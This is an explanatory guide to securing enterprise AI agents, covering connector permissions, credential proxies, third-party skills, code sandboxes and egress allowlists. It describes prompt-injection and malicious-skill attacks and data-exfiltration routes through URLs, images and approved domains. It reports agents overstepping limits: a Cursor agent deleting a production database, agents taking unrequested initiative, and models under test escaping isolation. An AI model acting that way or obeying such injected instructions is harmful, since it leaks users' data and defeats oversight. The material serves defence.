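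**Removing single actions.** A less restrictive option is to leave a connector on and remove the actions that could do the most harm. Clinton advises anyone who fears a deleted database to remove the delete action. However, administrators need to read the whole list of actions. Anthropic's Gmail connector has 24, and three of them send email: send_message, reply and forward. Blocking only send_message leaves the other two available. The connector also has create_filter, which sets up a mail filter that keeps handling incoming messages after the agent has finished.

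Users lose the cleanup that agents do well. Without the trash actions, for instance, they have to clear out spam by hand. The limit also covers only that connector, and Clinton notes that an agent with an engineer's browser or command line could delete the same resource by another route. Some ChatGPT apps offer no control over individual actions, and a connector can gain new actions after a company has approved it.

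OpenAI's administrator guide describes the provider's approval, the token's scopes and the action settings as separate checks. Turning off an action in ChatGPT does not withdraw the consent a user gave the provider, so the token still permits the action even though the agent can no longer take it. A company should also use a narrower scope where one exists, so that the application itself blocks the action.

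**Read-only access.** Gmail enforces this limit through its gmail.readonly scope, which would let the retailer's agent search and summarise the worker's mail but not send, file or delete anything. The agent can work out which refund is due, but the worker has to issue it. Read-only access prevents unwanted changes but does much less against disclosure, because the agent may still be able to send out what it reads through another tool.

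**Drafts without automatic sending.** Clinton recommends that an email agent that also uses web search results should, by default, write drafts but not send them. This keeps most of the benefit, because writing a reply usually takes longer than sending it. Work done without supervision benefits less. An agent that answers routine questions overnight would leave the worker drafts to review in the morning, and a worker who sends forty of them without reading them gets little protection.

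Vendors are moving away from this limit. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes a Gmail connector that can now send, reply and forward. It asks for approval by default, except in auto mode, which uses an automated check that Anthropic warns can miss risky actions. When the change arrived in August 2026, 9to5Google noted that Claude could send a reply "sight-unseen", and TechRadar reported that users were divided over the change. On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether members may skip approval, and they can also block sending entirely.

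OpenAI offers a middle option called parameter constraints, which limit the values an agent may pass to a tool. An administrator can let the agent send email only to approved domains. They can also let it search only messages from approved senders, which keeps out some untrusted content. The domain rule lets an agent that writes to colleagues send automatically again, with little risk of disclosing information outside the company. It helps the support worker far less, because the customers are all outsiders with ordinary email addresses. The retailer would need a rule that allows email only to the customer whose case is open, and that can't be written as a fixed list of domains.

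**A proxy that holds the tokens.** All these limits are easier to get around if the agent has the token itself. Code in the sandbox could copy the token to an attacker, who could then call the application directly and bypass every setting in the harness. Anthropic's hosted products keep the token outside the sandbox. In Claude Tag, according to Anthropic, any request from the agent's sandbox to an outside system passes through a proxy, which checks it against the administrator's rules and adds the credential. For some cloud systems, according to Anthropic's *Identity token reference*, Claude Tag presents a signed token naming the organisation and the agent instead of using a stored credential. OpenAI also keeps credentials out of the text the model reads.

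Users notice this limit least, and it mainly reduces their flexibility. A script written to log in with its own key has to go through the proxy instead, and the agent can't use a system that no administrator has set up. Setup errors can also be hard to diagnose. If Google's settings omit one requested scope, Claude reports only that it could not inject the credential. Connectors that run on an employee's own computer may not have this protection, because under the MCP standard local servers take credentials from their environment.

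The proxy prevents an attacker from stealing the token and using it later from somewhere else, where only expiry or revocation would stop them. But during the session, a manipulated agent can still make any request the proxy's rules allow, which may include sending a message to a stranger.

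## Skills and other add-ons from third parties

A proxy applies the same rules to a request whether the worker, a hidden instruction or a badly written skill prompted it. Skills still need separate attention because they only work if the agent follows their instructions, whereas developers train models to treat the contents of an email as information.

### How an agent finds and uses a skill

Every skill has a text file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes three stages of loading. When a session starts, the model receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. If a request matches a description, the agent opens the file and reads the full instructions, which are usually under 5,000 tokens. It opens reference files and runs scripts only when the task needs them.

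This lets a company install dozens of skills without overloading the model. The model can also run a script without first processing its code, because only the script's output enters the text. If the retailer's complaint skill included a script that checks refunds against a limit, the model would receive only "within limit", even if the script had also copied the customer's details to another server.

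A skill has no account or permissions of its own. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), an analysis of what skills can reach, a user installs a skill by copying a folder to where the agent looks for skills, and the skill then runs with the command line, files, network and credentials the agent already has. Most skills do not declare this access in a form that a user can inspect beforehand. Because the agent's access varies, the same skill is more dangerous in some environments than in others. According to Anthropic, a skill in Claude Code has the same network access as any other program on the computer, while a skill in the sandbox behind Anthropic's developer interface has none.

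### Harm without malicious code

Installing a skill resembles installing a browser extension or a software package, but a browser extension has to declare its permissions, which the browser enforces. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs or imports it, whereas a malicious skill runs while the agent works on a task. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test collection of malicious skills, explains how this timing helps an attacker disguise theft as progress on the task, for example by presenting password collection as "authentication setup".

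Publishing a skill is also easy. According to the security company Snyk (2026), publishers on ClawHub, a marketplace for the personal-assistant agent OpenClaw, needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account.

A skill can do harm through plain-language instructions alone. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an email skill that tells the agent to blind-copy an attacker's address on messages to several recipients, without asking or telling the user. The skill needs no malicious program because the agent can already send email. They argue that writing such a skill is closer to writing a phishing email than to writing an exploit.

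### The study of 98,380 skills

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index public GitHub repositories without vetting them. They searched the scripts for 14 suspicious patterns and used a language model to examine the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.

They then ran every candidate in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords as bait, and recorded its network traffic and file access. Two researchers separately reviewed each of the 762 skills that triggered at least one alarm and confirmed 157 as malicious, 0.16% of the collection.

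Of the 157, 118 ran injected commands or code downloaded from elsewhere, 107 targeted credentials and 90 sent data out. Many did several of these. One calculator skill opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the user's machine. Another skill copied a legitimate presentation skill almost exactly, but added three lines that made the agent run a "backup script", which uploaded the user's files. One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157, and each of those impersonated a different brand. Without that publisher, the confirmed rate would be 0.07%.

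Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the malicious elements in the SKILL.md files rather than in separate scripts, but the text in those files is often just a way to deliver ordinary malware. Only 16 of the 157 skills relied on overriding the agent's instructions without also running a remote script. In *MalSkillBench*'s collection of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86.3% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Blocking unknown downloads would therefore probably stop more of today's attacks than filtering for manipulative language, though it would not stop the email skill.

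Liu and colleagues treat their count of 157 malicious skills as a lower bound. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, and judged that 93.2% contained triggers that never fired during the test, such as a delay or a check for a company's live server. If all of these were malicious, the total would be about 4,000 skills, or 4% of the collection. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that most of the skills that set off an alarm but failed review were benign tools such as credential managers. The true rate is probably above 0.16%, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

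The study also counted listings rather than installations. If a company's staff picked 500 different skills at random from these registries, the chance of getting at least one of the 157 would be about 55%. Staff don't pick at random, and the study has no download figures to show whether people choose better or worse than chance. It also excludes private skills and vendors' own collections. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them, but a later count in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills, so the January rate may no longer hold.

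### Where the 36% figure comes from

People also cite a much larger figure, that about 36% of skills contain flaws. It comes from a February 2026 Snyk article with a headline about prompt injection in 36% of skills and "1467 Malicious Payloads". The article's own figures contradict the headline. Snyk found at least one security issue of any severity in 1,467 of 3,984 skills from ClawHub (36.82%). Its scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6%, and its researchers confirmed 76 skills (1.9%) as malicious. Snyk sells security scanning and announced support for scanning skills in the same article.

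The accompanying technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), is more careful to separate malicious skills from vulnerable ones. Its lower-severity categories flag exposure to risk rather than malicious intent. The largest category, at 17.7%, covers skills that fetch outside content. The retailer's complaint skill would belong there if it told the agent to look up the courier's delay notice. Another 8.7% can access money, as a skill for paying invoices must.

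The two versions also give different figures for the share of skills that contain passwords or keys. The figure is 10.9% in the article and 0.7%, or 34 skills, in the technical report. Both give 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so the article probably repeats that number by mistake.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an earlier study by some members of Liu's team, found risky patterns in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. It warns that such rates are likely to be unstable because the skills dated from about two months after Claude Code introduced the format.

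| Study | Skills | Skills with a flagged pattern | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | 26.1% | Not tested by running them |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 36.8% | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% | 0.16% |

The flagged rates differ mainly because each study used different criteria for flagging a skill. The confirmed rates are more comparable, but they come from different marketplaces, and Snyk's staff did not have time to review every skill their scanner flagged.

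Careless flaws still matter, because an attacker can post hidden instructions on a page that a non-malicious skill fetches. A company can repair a carelessly written skill and keep using it, but after finding a malicious one, it has to remove the skill and replace every credential the agent could reach while the skill was installed.

### When an approved add-on changes

All of these studies examined skills as they stood on a particular day. A company's review of an add-on has the same limitation, because the add-on can change afterwards. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that can only read today but gains a write action in an update. If new actions become available automatically, the agent can use them before anyone has reviewed them.

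A single new sentence can change what a skill does, and it can arrive without any update to the installed files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill from Moltbook, a site where agents post, that instructs the agent to check the site periodically for a newer version and overwrite its own instructions. Whoever runs the site could redirect the agents of its 1.5 million users by editing one page. About 2.9% of the ClawHub skills depended on outside content that could change their behaviour in this way.

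Marketplaces that only link to skills hosted by other people add another weak point. *Context Matters* (2026), which analysed 238,180 skills, showed that attackers could hijack skills listed in two marketplaces. It also found that 21,800 listed skills had disappeared from their repositories.

The problem exists inside companies too. Requests to Anthropic's interface use the latest version of a skill unless the developer specifies a version, so Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* warns that an upload by anyone in the workspace immediately changes what live agents run. When an employee shares a skill directly with colleagues, the colleagues get each new version, unreviewed, the next time they use the skill.

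### Catalogues, pinned versions and scanning

The first control is an internal catalogue of company-approved add-ons, each with a named owner who can explain or withdraw it if it causes problems. Anthropic recommends recording a skill's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and latest test results. OpenAI similarly prefers skills that the organisation owns to those downloaded from a public marketplace.

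Someone other than the author should review each skill before it enters the catalogue. Anthropic's checklist includes reading every file, running the scripts in a sandbox and confirming that any web addresses lead where they should. The reviewer also has to consider what the skill could do by combining its abilities, such as reading files and using the network.

A company can then pin the version, so agents keep using the reviewed copy until someone approves another. Anthropic suggests storing a checksum, a short value computed from the files, and comparing it at deployment to detect changes. Pinning does not help with a skill like Moltbook's, because the reviewed file contains a command to fetch new instructions. A reviewer should reject such skills or have someone copy the outside material into the folder.

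Pinning is only useful if each new version gets a fresh review, and those reviews slow down updates. If the retailer has forty skills and each changes once a month, that makes about two reviews every working day. If the refund limit changes on Monday and the reviewer gets to the skill on Thursday, the agent drafts replies with the old limit for three days. Security fixes also have to wait for review.

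Reviews go faster when reviewers see only what changed. Claude's review page works this way, so the three lines added to the presentation skill would stand out there, but only if the company already had the original skill.

OpenAI lets administrators choose in advance how ChatGPT handles new actions added to a connector. It can enable all of them, enable only those that read data, or disable them until someone reviews them. The last option is the safest, but it makes employees wait for useful features. The setting covers only new actions, so it would probably not apply to a change in what an existing action does.

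Automated scanning is quicker than human review. On Claude's Enterprise plan, a scan usually takes a few minutes. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes a similar check that can block an uploaded skill or mark it as needing review. Anthropic's scan applies only to skills that members upload or edit in Claude's own apps, so it doesn't check a folder that a developer copies straight into Claude Code's directory. It also doesn't cover skills that were already in the organisation, uploads through the developer interface, or organisations with certain data-protection settings.

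Scanners also disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Rivera, Appel and Paz, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and no two agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. Liu and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner on their collection and found that at most 1.1% of its alarms could have been correct. It flagged routine commands, such as clearing a temporary folder.

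Snyk reports much better results for its own scanner, which caught 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no critical alarms on 100 popular skills. But Snyk's researchers found those malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner had flagged, so the test could hardly show what the scanner misses.

Careful human review also has limits. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mail skill whose code always sends whatever text the agent writes. One version's instructions call for a fixed template, and another's call for copying in a password from the conversation. Both versions have the same code, so checking the code alone cannot distinguish them. A human reviewer would notice the password instruction, but might miss a vaguer one that causes a leak only in certain conversations. The paper concludes that when a review cannot distinguish a safe version from a leaking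 one, the system must keep checking the skill's actions as they happen.

### Skills that employees write

A company can avoid strangers' skills by having its own staff write its skills. According to the website of the open Agent Skills format, agents lack the context to do real work reliably, and skills supply it. The website makes this argument in general terms, without measurements, but the SkillsBench results support it. The retailer's support team knows which complaints deserve an apology and which deserve a refund, but a security team doesn't, so most skills would be late or wrong if the security team had to write them all.

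Letting employees write skills in the approved product also gives the security team information about them. ChatGPT administrators can download each skill and see its owner, who has access to it and how often people used it in the past 30 days. Claude administrators can see who has shared a skill and whether it passed the scan, but not the contents of skills that users created or shared among themselves. If the company turns off skill creation, employees may keep the same instructions in a personal document and paste them into each chat, where nobody can review or correct them centrally.

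ChatGPT has separate permissions for creating skills and uploading files, so the retailer could let employees write skills but not import them. An employee could still paste a stranger's instructions into the editor, but this would be slower and would leave out most bundled scripts. Claude has a single setting for creating and uploading skills.

A sensible compromise is to let people write and use their own skills freely, and to require review when a skill spreads to others. The default settings don't do this. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, members on Team plans can normally publish skills to the whole company without review. Members on Enterprise plans with scanning turned on normally can too, once the skill passes the scan. Sharing with individual colleagues is usually on by default and never requires an owner's approval. Even under the stricter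 setting, which requires review, owners' submissions are exempt, although Anthropic advises enterprises not to let authors review their own skills.

Home-made skills can still contain careless mistakes. An employee may paste a password into one to make a script work, and everyone who receives the skill then has the password. Instructions also go out of date. If the author of the complaint skill leaves the company, the published skill stays in Claude's library, and the agent will go on applying last year's refund rules until someone else takes over the skill.

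## Code execution

An agent can run a skill's scripts only if it has permission to execute code, and that permission also lets it write and run its own scripts. Code execution therefore needs limits even if the company reviews every skill.

### An interpreter is a general permission

A connector's action does one job that a developer defined. The retailer's agent can use the search action to look up different customers, but not to delete a file. An interpreter, such as Python or the shell (which runs the commands people type into a terminal), runs whatever code it receives. Code can read files, open network connections and start other programs, so permission to run one interpreter is close to permission to do anything the environment allows. This probably explains why coding agents with only a code-execution tool did about as well as agents with their usual tools.

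Rules about individual commands give less control than they seem to. Claude Code users can write rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. A rule for a code formatter permits little beyond formatting, but a rule for Python, which many users have written, permits any program the agent can write in Python. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode suspends such rules, along with rules for unrestricted shell access and for package managers' run commands. Anthropic admits that any such list will be incomplete.

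Inspecting each command before it runs gives only partial protection. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, OpenCode, analyses every shell command and asks the user before a file command reaches outside the project. This check works when the command includes the file's location. But a command that runs a script may include only the script's name, and OpenCode has no operating-system isolation to limit what the script does.

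Permissions can also overlap. *Aletheia* notes that a file stays accessible through permission for its whole folder even after someone deletes the permission for the file itself. Similarly, if the retailer removes the delete action from its database connector, an engineer's agent with a shell and the engineer's cloud login can still delete the database from the command line.

Something similar reportedly happened to PocketOS, a software provider for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the company's founder said that a Cursor agent deleted its production database and backups with a single command on 24 April 2026. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging (test) environment. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, it used a broadly scoped token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the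 hosting provider. If this account is accurate, a token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, whatever the agent tried to do.

Anthropic has recorded smaller incidents internally. One agent attempted changes to a production database, and another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes both to agents taking more initiative than the user intended, with no attacker involved.

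### What each part of a sandbox stops

Limiting what running code can reach is easier than predicting what it will do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox is effective only if it covers every relevant effect. The paper includes environment variables among the things to limit, because these settings, which programs inherit, often contain passwords.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the guide to Claude Code's built-in sandbox, explains that by default commands can write only to the folder where the agent is working but can read almost the whole computer. A mistaken command therefore can't delete an employee's documents in other folders, but it can read their private keys unless someone blocks the folders that hold them.

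Programs that manage servers or install packages often need to write outside the project, so they fail until someone adds an exception. A broad exception can undo the restriction. If it lets the agent edit the shell's startup file, for example, the agent can add a command that runs outside the sandbox the next time the user opens a terminal. Cursor and Anthropic also protect some files inside the project, such as scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. Anthropic warns that on Linux, its separate sandbox runtime lists these files only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect those in a repository the agent creates later.

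Process limits have to apply to every program the agent's code starts, or a script could escape them by launching another program. These limits also keep the code away from other software on the machine, which breaks tools that rely on a program running outside the sandbox. Docker, which developers use to package and run software, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Users can make it work by letting sandboxed code contact Docker's control socket, but Anthropic warns that this effectively gives the code access to the whole computer.

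The strength of process isolation depends partly on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests for files and network connections. Ordinary containers, which package a program with its own files, share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let code escape. Prasakis, who built a sandbox that uses microVMs (small virtual machines with their own kernels), argues in *SideKernel* (2026) that they isolate code better than containers do, but leaves open how microVMs compare with Seatbelt, the macOS feature that Claude Code and Cursor use. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter alternative, argues that starting a container or microVM can add too much overhead for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

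Keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects them even when the agent's own user gives the harmful instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic found that a researcher could trick an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent out the employee's cloud credentials. The model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could have stopped the leak.

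As with connectors, the drawback is that scripts which log in for themselves stop working unless a proxy adds the credential. Prasakis's sandbox has such a proxy for the user's Claude login but not yet for the user's other passwords.

Network limits stop code from sending out what it reads, but they also stop it from downloading packages. The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex partly avoids this problem. According to OpenAI, it has a setup phase that can use the network to install the packages a project specifies before the agent starts. This doesn't help if the agent later needs another package.

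File limits and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic explains that a compromised agent could send out any private key it can read if it had no network limits, and could tamper with the system to regain network access if it had no file limits.

### Gaps in coverage and everyday friction

Some agents' sandboxes restrict only part of what the agent does. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Anthropic notes that the agent's file tools and any local MCP servers run directly on the computer. The file tools follow permission rules instead. To isolate all of these together, a company has to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

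The default settings also favour getting work done. According to Anthropic, if software that the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can ask the user for permission to rerun it outside. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and a company that relies on the sandbox should do so, although Claude Code will then be unable to do some tasks.

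Sandboxes add friction, but they can also make agents faster to use, because an agent that can't do much harm needs to ask for permission less often. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts with its sandbox. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's agents stop 40% less often when sandboxed. Both companies sell the agents they measured, and both figures count interruptions, not finished work. Haugland also describes agents that kept retrying a blocked command without requesting wider permissions. Performance improved once the harness showed the agent which restriction had caused the failure.

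Most users of coding agents may still work without a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 of them and found that 38.2% used a sandbox and 51.5% never had. Of those who never had, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. The survey was informal and drew mainly on the researcher's professional and university circles. A third of respondents worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among coding-agent users in general. The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most often about network connections, rebuilding their tools and logins from scratch, and sharing files with the rest of the computer.

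### Laptop, company server or temporary machine

An agent on an employee's laptop can use the employee's files, installed programs and logins, which is convenient but also means a mistake can do the most damage there. For Cursor's Mac users, Haugland rejected virtual machines because they start slowly and use too much memory, and containers because they run only Linux programs.

Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine where only the folder the user selects is visible, because the typical user can't judge whether a shell command is dangerous. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved everything except code execution outside. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies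 use to monitor employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

Running the agent on a company server keeps it away from employees' personal files and logins, and lets the company choose the software, accounts and network rules. But the company must also secure all of this itself. A server inside the company's network may be able to reach systems that a laptop can't, and it may hold a powerful service account. If the same machine handles many tasks, a file that a manipulated agent alters during one task can affect later ones. Anthropic expects this kind of persistence to become a bigger risk as agents keep more material between sessions.

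A temporary remote machine is deleted after one task, along with any changes the agent made to it. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic runs the virtual machine and keeps the user's GitHub token outside it, giving the agent a more limited credential for the repository. The agent can't damage the user's laptop or use anything on it. This is little help to an engineer testing an app on a phone plugged into the laptop, but it is enough for the support worker's spreadsheet of disputed charges. The provider also holds a copy of the company's code, unless the company runs these sessions on its own infrastructure and secures them itself.

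None of the three options changes what the model provider receives, since the files the agent reads still go to the model.

Choosing where an agent runs is only useful if employees can't run it somewhere else. Claude Code can enforce only its built-in sandbox. If a company recommends a container instead, Anthropic says employees can ignore the recommendation unless the company uses device management to block the agent outside the container. OpenAI (2026) requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox and prevents them from overriding that setting. Common harmless commands, such as listing pull requests, can run outside the sandbox without approval.

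Even strong isolation can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under test got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation software held up while flaws appeared in the parts Anthropic had written itself, which suggests where to look for weaknesses. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products are rarely documented thoroughly, though he praises Anthropic's account as an exception. Without such documentation, buyers often can't check for these weaknesses.

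### A parser bug in a hostile repository

An example from OpenAI shows what a sandbox can and can't do. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, a program that reads structured text. The agent can read the private code repository, run approved tests and submit its fix as a draft pull request. It isn't allowed to bypass security controls or release code to production. However, the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test.

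If the agent follows the instruction, several boundaries limit the result. The table goes through OpenAI's example and adds the harm each boundary still allows.

| What the agent might do | What stops it | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Install the unapproved package | A policy that blocks unapproved packages | A harmful package that someone approved by mistake can read the repository |
| Disable the security test | Repository rules that block the change from merging | The draft lacks the test until someone restores it |
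| Send the private code to an outsider | Limits on network destinations | The code can still leave through a permitted destination |
| Merge the change or put it into production | The agent's credentials allow neither | A reviewer may approve a harmful change |

The sandbox does little to stop the agent from disabling the test, because the agent has to be able to edit files in the repository to fix the bug, and the test is one of those files. The rule that protects the test therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't change, which rules out a settings file in the same repository. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

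Where an agent runs code matters most if a harmful package gets installed. On a laptop without a sandbox, the package could use the developer's cloud login. A temporary machine without credentials has no login to steal, though the package could still read and alter the repository.

OpenAI concedes that the agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change. The change could be a subtle flaw in the parser, which no package policy or test rule would detect. If a developer downloads the draft and runs it on a laptop, the code also leaves the sandbox and runs with the developer's own access.

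In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), layered enforcement cut attack success from 98.3% to 7.7% on a benchmark of 313 cases. The operating-system sandbox accounted for the final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%. The layered enforcement also denied 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

### How Anthropic lets an agent write its code

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for much of its own programming. Clinton reports that, as of July 2026, an internal agent resembling Claude Tag writes more than half of the code the company submits for review. The agent works in temporary virtual machines, separate from Anthropic's production keys and accounts, and a person reviews every change before it is merged. Clinton calls these the main reasons the company can do this safely.

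Willison's notes on a July 2026 interview give a higher figure, 65%. It covers only product-engineering pull requests from the team that builds Claude Code, so it doesn't contradict Clinton's.

Both numbers come from a company that sells such agents, and they measure only volume, not how many of the agent's changes reviewers rejected or how many accepted changes later caused problems. Still, they show that an agent can do a large share of a software company's programming without access to production, so withholding production keys need not reduce its output much.

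This arrangement depends heavily on the reviewers. The temporary machine limits what the agent can do while it works, but once a change merges, the code runs with whatever access the product has. If agents write code faster than people can read it carefully, reviewers may start to approve changes after a quick look. More complex code also takes longer to review, and code grew more complex in the open-source projects that adopted Cursor.

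Other companies may find it harder to separate the agent from production than to adopt the agent. At a small company where engineers keep production keys on their laptops and release their own changes, an agent on one of those laptops can use the keys and release changes too. To prevent this, the company would have to move the keys elsewhere and require a second person to approve each release.

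## Outbound network access

Moving production keys off a laptop does not protect the data an agent must read for its work, such as customers' complaints for the retailer's agent or source code for a coding agent. Whether that data can reach an outsider depends largely on what the agent's software can contact over the network.

Network access brings in outside material, such as the courier's notice about delays, and any page the agent fetches may contain hidden instructions. It also gives data a way out, even when the agent can only read web pages, because fetching a page means sending a request that includes the page's full address. An address can hold a good deal of text after the site's name, and many search forms use that space to pass on what a person typed. A manipulated agent could put a customer's details there, and whoever ran the site could read them in the server's log, even if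 the page itself were blank.

### Ways out that are easy to miss

A web address can leak data even if the agent never visits it. Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring* warns that a link in an agent's answer may encode sensitive data, which goes to an outside server if the user clicks the link. Images and link previews can leak data without a click. PromptArmor's *What is the risk of each Microsoft Copilot* explains that a program displaying a web image has to request it from whatever address the model chose, and that many chat programs automatically fetch a preview of any link. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, but both mechanisms are ordinary features of email and chat software. These requests come from the user's own program, so network limits on the agent's sandbox don't apply to them.

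Web search tools can also leak data. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a flaw that Abi Raghuram reported in the note-taking product Notion in September 2025. The agent's web search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a hidden instruction in a PDF could make the agent use the tool to send a client list to an outsider's server.

Messages are a more obvious route for leaks, and they include more than email. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) lists chat posts, calendar invitations and interactive cards whose buttons submit data elsewhere. If outsiders can read a code repository, an agent with access to it can publish data there in a proposed change or a comment. Some file storage services create links that let anyone who has them download the file. Such a link is short enough to fit inside a web address, so leaking a small amount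 of text can expose a large document.

A company can also misjudge what its network setting covers. Cassidy's *Code sandbox*, the documentation for an agent-building platform, states that the platform's network controls apply to code execution but not to web search, web fetching or connectors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* reports the same gap for web search and web fetching in Claude Cowork. An agent may therefore still be able to fetch web pages after an administrator switches off network access for code. The alliance recommends disabling web search unless people explicitly need it, which would make the agent much less useful for research.

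### How an egress allowlist works

Suppose the retailer allows its agent's code to contact only the courier's website. The code requests the page about delays. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so the request goes through a proxy, a separate program that passes traffic on. The proxy checks that the courier's website is on the allowlist and fetches the page. If a hidden instruction in a customer's email later makes the code try to contact a server not on the list, the proxy blocks the request and the code gets an error.

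The code must have no route out except the proxy, or an attacker could instruct it to use another one. The agent must also be unable to edit the egress allowlist, or it could add a destination. Clinton sets out both conditions and calls the allowlist "your strongest control against prompt injection". He reasons that an attacker who has manipulated the agent still has to get the data out, and can't if the company chose every reachable destination.

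The proxy only has to compare destination names, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack, whereas a filter for hidden instructions has to tell malicious sentences from innocent ones. This matters most when the harmful instruction looks legitimate, as it did when Anthropic's researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that sent out cloud credentials. Blocking the outbound connection prevents the theft even though the agent still has private data and reads the attacker's text. Willison, who doesn't sell an agent, also prefers this remedy because he thinks it reduces agents' usefulness less than removing private data or outside content would.

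However, an allowlist prevents only disclosure. A manipulated agent behind a perfect proxy could still draft a reply promising the wrong refund, or delete a file it has permission to delete. Clinton's reasoning also assumes that attackers control no part of an approved destination. Anthropic had already learned from one of its own products that this assumption can be false.

### When an approved destination is the way out

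Anthropic used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves every function the agent can reach there. For example, approving a file-storage site so an agent can download a template may also let it upload files to any account there.

Researchers have demonstrated the problem in at least three products, each with a different design flaw.

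Customer data could leak from Salesforce's Agentforce through an expired web domain, according to Noma's ForcedLeak report of September 2025. The domain was still on Salesforce's list of sites from which its pages could load images, and anyone could have bought it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News. Noma's researchers registered it and received customer data through an image request. Salesforce has since taken back the domain.

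Salesforce's patches, which limit where agents can send their output, created work for customers. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or face disruption once enforcement began on 8 September 2025. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains that this newer agent goes further and removes web addresses by default, so an administrator who connects Google Drive must also add Google's address before the connection fully works.

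Claude Cowork had a different flaw, which PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated in January 2026, two days after the product's release. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. The proxy checked each request's destination but not whose account it used, so a manipulated agent could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

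Anthropic has since added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. Anthropic's servers could not have done this check, because requests from Cowork look like any other customer's when they arrive. The proxy that failed was one of the parts Anthropic had written itself.

The Microsoft Copilot Cowork case of May 2026 showed how a seemingly harmless message from an agent to its own user could leak files. Microsoft's *Application card* for the product describes user approval before the agent sends email or posts in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, as the main safety mechanism. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that the agent skipped approval when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this. Such a message could contain an image from an outside site, and opening the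 message sent data to that site. The data could include links that let anyone download the user's files.

PromptArmor treated this as a risk of the product's design instead of a single bug. As a workaround, it suggested that administrators block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, where Microsoft's customers store shared files, so the agent can't get download links for those files. The block also stops users from downloading, printing or syncing the files, or opening them in Word or Excel. The agent can still read the files, so the block probably wouldn't stop it from leaking text from them by the same route. A more direct fix would be to stop showing outside images in messages the agent writes, or to require approval for these messages too.

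The Copilot attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. This shows that a route existed, but not how often criminals use such routes.

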